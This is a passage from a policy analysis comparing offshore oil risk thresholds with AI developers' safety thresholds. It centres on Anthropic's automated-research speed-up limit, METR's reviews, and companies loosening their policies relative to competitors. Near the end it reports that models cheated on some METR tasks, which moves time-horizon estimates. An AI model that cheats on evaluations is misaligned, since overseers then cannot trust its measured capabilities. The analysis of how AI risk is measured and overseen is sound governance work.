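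They also wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests. It would then have less reason to understate its risk, as with the TRIF limit that Crawley and colleagues treated as approximate.

One of their safeguards, new compared with offshore practice, would have separate assessors each estimate one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the material or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step doesn't know whether the total exceeds the limit, and so cannot adjust the estimate to meet it. This does not correct a bias that all the assessors share. If five assessors each underestimate their step by 15%, the product of their estimates is 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the true value.

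Separate limits for different dangers can hide the total risk, as with Norway's cut-off for each type of accident. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues use this case to show that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios. Otherwise, an AI developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each of ten scenarios could accept a total risk of about 1 in 1,000 without exceeding any single limit.

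### What specialists expect

Many specialists share the worry about low estimates. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement), and 166 took part.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
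| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| There is a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk | 1.23 |
| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents expected companies to downplay risks, but did not report that any company had done so. As a remedy, they strongly agreed (1.49) that a company should further examine any model that exceeds a risk threshold, but they were neutral about a rule barring its release.

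Private-sector respondents supported some of the obligations less than the others did. On average, they were about neutral (−0.08) on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while the others leaned in favour (0.70). Private-sector respondents also agreed less that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. About a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, so their averages come from few people.

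*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) summarised a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposed sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards attached to each tier. It recommended that developers use numbers where they can model the risk, detailed scenarios where numeric estimates would be too uncertain, and capability tests where even scenarios fail.

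They considered cyberattacks a good candidate for numeric thresholds. Small attacks on weak systems will probably come before large attacks on strong ones, and existing reporting systems will record many of them. A regulator could then compare a developer's estimates with actual attacks, as it could compare predicted and counted gas leaks offshore. The severity of losing control over an AI system is much harder to estimate.

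This arrangement has the same weakness as Ersdal's classification of Norwegian projects. A developer whose numeric estimate exceeds the threshold has a reason to argue that its risk shouldn't be assessed numerically, so someone independent would have to decide whether it should be.

Koessler and colleagues, the survey and the Oxford memo are not three independent sources, because Jonas Schuett co-wrote all of them.

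### Who sets the thresholds and who checks them

At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The provisions it quotes from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others use terms such as "high or critical capability" and "uplift", not a maximum probability of harm.

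The European Union also lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable. Its AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training to identify models that need closer attention. That number is easy to check, but it measures the effort that went into a model and is a poor measure of the harm the model could do. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finalized in July 2025, agree to define their own risk tiers in terms of capabilities. They may add risk estimates and must include a safety margin. A European regulator can therefore ask a company to justify its criterion, but the Code sets no numeric risk limit equivalent to Britain's 1 in 1,000.

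Caputo and colleagues point out that who should decide how much risk is acceptable is a political question, which governments have so far left to the AI companies. Norway similarly let operators set their own FAR limits, and the operators had good commercial reasons to choose generous ones.

The companies also calculate the results. The Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. However, outsiders have examined some of Anthropic's claims and have not always agreed.

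Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report and did not think it adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A company that publishes such a review discloses more than an offshore operator usually does, since most QRAs are confidential.

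### A limit of two

Anthropic has two tests for automated research. The first is whether a model could replace the company's research scientists and engineers. The second, as Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is whether AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By the time the second test is met, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

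The threshold measures speed rather than harm, but it is still informative about manipulation because it is numeric and the company that set it also calculates the result.

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the risk report Anthropic published in August still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because the company's best tests had become too easy for the models. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It reported that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and that external testing was consistent with this.

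Meanwhile, METR had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, where it looked at internal data, saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, that progress on well-defined tasks had become roughly twice as fast.

METR also reviewed the August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' review and concluded that, by her reading of Anthropic's policy, the company had crossed the threshold (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating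 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Four days later, Anthropic released two versions of a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the system card estimated the speed-up at 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic concluded that the model did not double the company's pace of progress.

### How many ways to measure a speed-up?

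The estimates all measure the same company's progress, but they differ depending on which models the analyst included and how the analyst treated the test scores. Most are based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The speed-up is the index's recent growth rate divided by its growth rate before October 2025.

*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in its card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that were still unreleased. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's results under other methods.

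| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 card | 1.88 (interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

An analyst could stay below 2 with several of these methods, and one who wanted to exceed it could also find a way. Unlike in the oil platform examples, the analyst doesn't have to change any physical input, only decide which models belong on the graph.

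According to Infobae, METR cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it is. Because the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to verify, it may also overstate progress on messier work.

Staff surveys gave a far higher number. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR gave this estimate little weight because people had answered informal polls with little thought, and because completing individual tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company progress 12 times as fast.

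The word "attributable" leaves more room. METR tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%. If the total speed-up is 1.9, one simple way to calculate the part due to AI is

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

By this calculation, AI alone doubles the pace only when the total speed-up reaches 2.25. From the same evidence, a critic could compare 1.9 with the limit and a company could compare 1.72. They would also disagree about how reliable the 80% figure is, since METR called it very uncertain and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

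Anthropic's statement in September that its measures "do not show" a doubling leaves open whether it must act only once a doubling is shown, or as soon as one can't be ruled out. If the interval around 1.88 keeps its proportions at other estimates, a company that must act as soon as the interval includes 2 would have to act at an estimate of about 1.65. If it must act only when the whole interval is above 2, it could wait until about 2.3. A rule that compares the central estimate with 2 falls in between. Mowshowitz prefers the cautious rule. He points out that 32 of 100 repeated fits to the data gave a speed-up of 2 or more, so Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold.

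METR's measurements of other models vary even more. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated.

Suppose a model tries 100 long tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the analyst leaves out those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two.

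A limit of 50 hours would have fallen between METR's lowest figure and the other two. But METR had no limit to meet, published all three figures and called none of them robust. The figures measure capability, not risk, but they are evidence of how much freedom an honest analyst has, and a developer that publishes only one figure has the same freedom.

### The company that declared itself over the limit

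On 10 November, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its planned share offering. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company had determined that it met the threshold for AI research. Its policy applies if the company "observes or expects" a specified acceleration, and Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

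This counts against the simple view that a company will do whatever it takes to stay below its numeric limit. Anthropic's central estimate was under 2, and it could have kept arguing that nobody had shown a doubling.

The timing reflects less well on Anthropic. It treated the threshold as met only because of future models, which allowed it to release Mythos 5.2 as a model that did not cross it. The prospectus also differs from a system card because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors about its business. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began presenting the offering to investors on the same day. Some investors may regard faster research as good news, so it is not clear that Anthropic wanted a low estimate.

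Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of motivated reasoning and calls it plausible that the company deliberately made Mythos 5.2 worse at AI research to get it under the limit. His evidence is that METR had tested an earlier version that was better at this work. That fits his theory, but a developer may change a model before release for many reasons, including cost and safety, and he cites no internal document or witness. If Anthropic did weaken the model to meet the limit, that would be closer to improving the platform than to adjusting the analysis, as long as the company was not using the stronger version internally.

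The rising estimates don't establish that Anthropic adjusted its method selectively, either. Its figure went from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card (by Mowshowitz's account) to 1.7 and then 1.88 within about seven weeks. A company that revised its method only to get lower results would not usually produce rising estimates. The increases do suggest that the September judgement was out of date almost as soon as Anthropic published it.

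METR's work also shows the value and limits of outside review. The reviewers reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic did, and they were free to publish their main findings about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy.

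His reason may well be sincere, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk under review. But outsiders are still in a worse position than a Dutch inspector, who can load a company's input files and repeat the calculation.

### Moving the limit instead of the estimate

A developer that finds a threshold inconvenient can also change the threshold or what happens when a model crosses it. Norwegian operators can do the same with their FAR limits but have had little need to. AI companies have revised their safety policies every year or so.

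Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models. The clearest provisions let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would push for regulation in the United States.

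OpenAI added a similar provision in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind introduced a broad reference to competitors in February 2025 and removed it in September, but kept a narrower one for security levels.

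The companies' argument has some force, because strict safeguards on one model protect few people if anyone can get dangerous help from a competitor's. But a company has to know that the competitor's model is equally capable and less well protected, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually know this. A company may have only the competitor's publicity to go by, which can exaggerate the model's abilities and leave out its safeguards. If the company therefore overestimates the risk from that model, the effect is the same as if it had underestimated the risk from its own.

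The argument also fails where harm grows with the number of users. If 10 million people use an unsafe chatbot and a second company with 10 million users drops the same safeguards, roughly twice as many people are exposed to bad medical advice. Small increases can also accumulate. If each company in turn allows itself 5% more risk than its riskiest competitor, the accepted risk is 63% higher after ten steps (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

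Haugen's proposal for Norway also tied the criterion to the industry's current level of risk, but he wanted it to tighten as the industry improved. The AI provisions allow the standard to loosen, because the least careful developer can set it for the others. The European Code appears to permit such comparisons with openly available models when a company decides how well to protect its own model from theft. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether the Code permits them for other safeguards.

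Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This made the consequences of crossing any threshold less severe, which reduced the incentive to keep risk estimates low.

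None of these companies hid the changes, so "manipulation" would be the wrong word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if it technically isn't. If he is right, the numbers matter less than the judgement of the people applying them, and outsiders have to trust that judgement.

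### How AI differs from an oil platform

In both industries, the company that would pay for extra protection also calculates whether it needs any. They differ in most other respects.

| | Offshore | Advanced AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Decades of leak records, very few disasters | Frequent capability tests, little data on serious harm |
| Who sets the limit? | HSE policy in Britain; operators and the state in Norway | Mostly the developer |
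| Who calculates? | The operator or its consultants | The developer |
| Outside review | HSE must accept the safety case; Norway has no explicit approval of the analysis | By invitation, with redactions |
| Cost of failing | A redesign, or in Britain no permission to operate | Extra safeguards, under a policy that the developer can revise |

Data on the likelihood of a catastrophe are worse for AI. The hypothetical analysts who disagreed about biological attacks gave estimates that differed by a factor of ten, and no inspector could have determined from records who was right. This is weak knowledge by Ersdal's test, so a numeric limit would offer little protection.

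AI developers can check their judgements about capabilities more easily than offshore analysts can check their risk estimates, because they can test every new model, and new models appear every few weeks. Evidence against Anthropic's September judgement appeared in November, whereas an optimistic estimate of a refuge's failure rate could go uncorrected for the life of the platform. In this respect, a capability threshold is closer to a limit on a bank's trading risk, since losses can show within a year that the bank's estimate was too low. The banks understated their risk anyway, so quick feedback doesn't guarantee honesty, but it lets outsiders notice when an estimate is wrong.

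Even so, METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 for one company over one year. That range puts the threshold at best in Ersdal's middle category, where a limit needs a prescribed method. Anthropic's policy would be harder to manipulate if it fixed in advance which models count, which index to use and which end of the confidence interval to compare with 2. The survey's respondents similarly wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds. But a fixed method would soon be outdated, since Anthropic's best tests were already too easy by August.

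The comparison is hardest to make because the penalties for crossing AI thresholds are weak. An operator cannot run a British offshore platform without an accepted safety case, so a result just below the limit can be very valuable. Anthropic says it crossed its own threshold, and the rules it had written for itself then required it to strengthen security and monitoring. A developer facing such mild consequences has only a modest reason to adjust its analysis. If a government made these thresholds conditions for releasing a model, they would offer more protection but also increase the reward for a low estimate.
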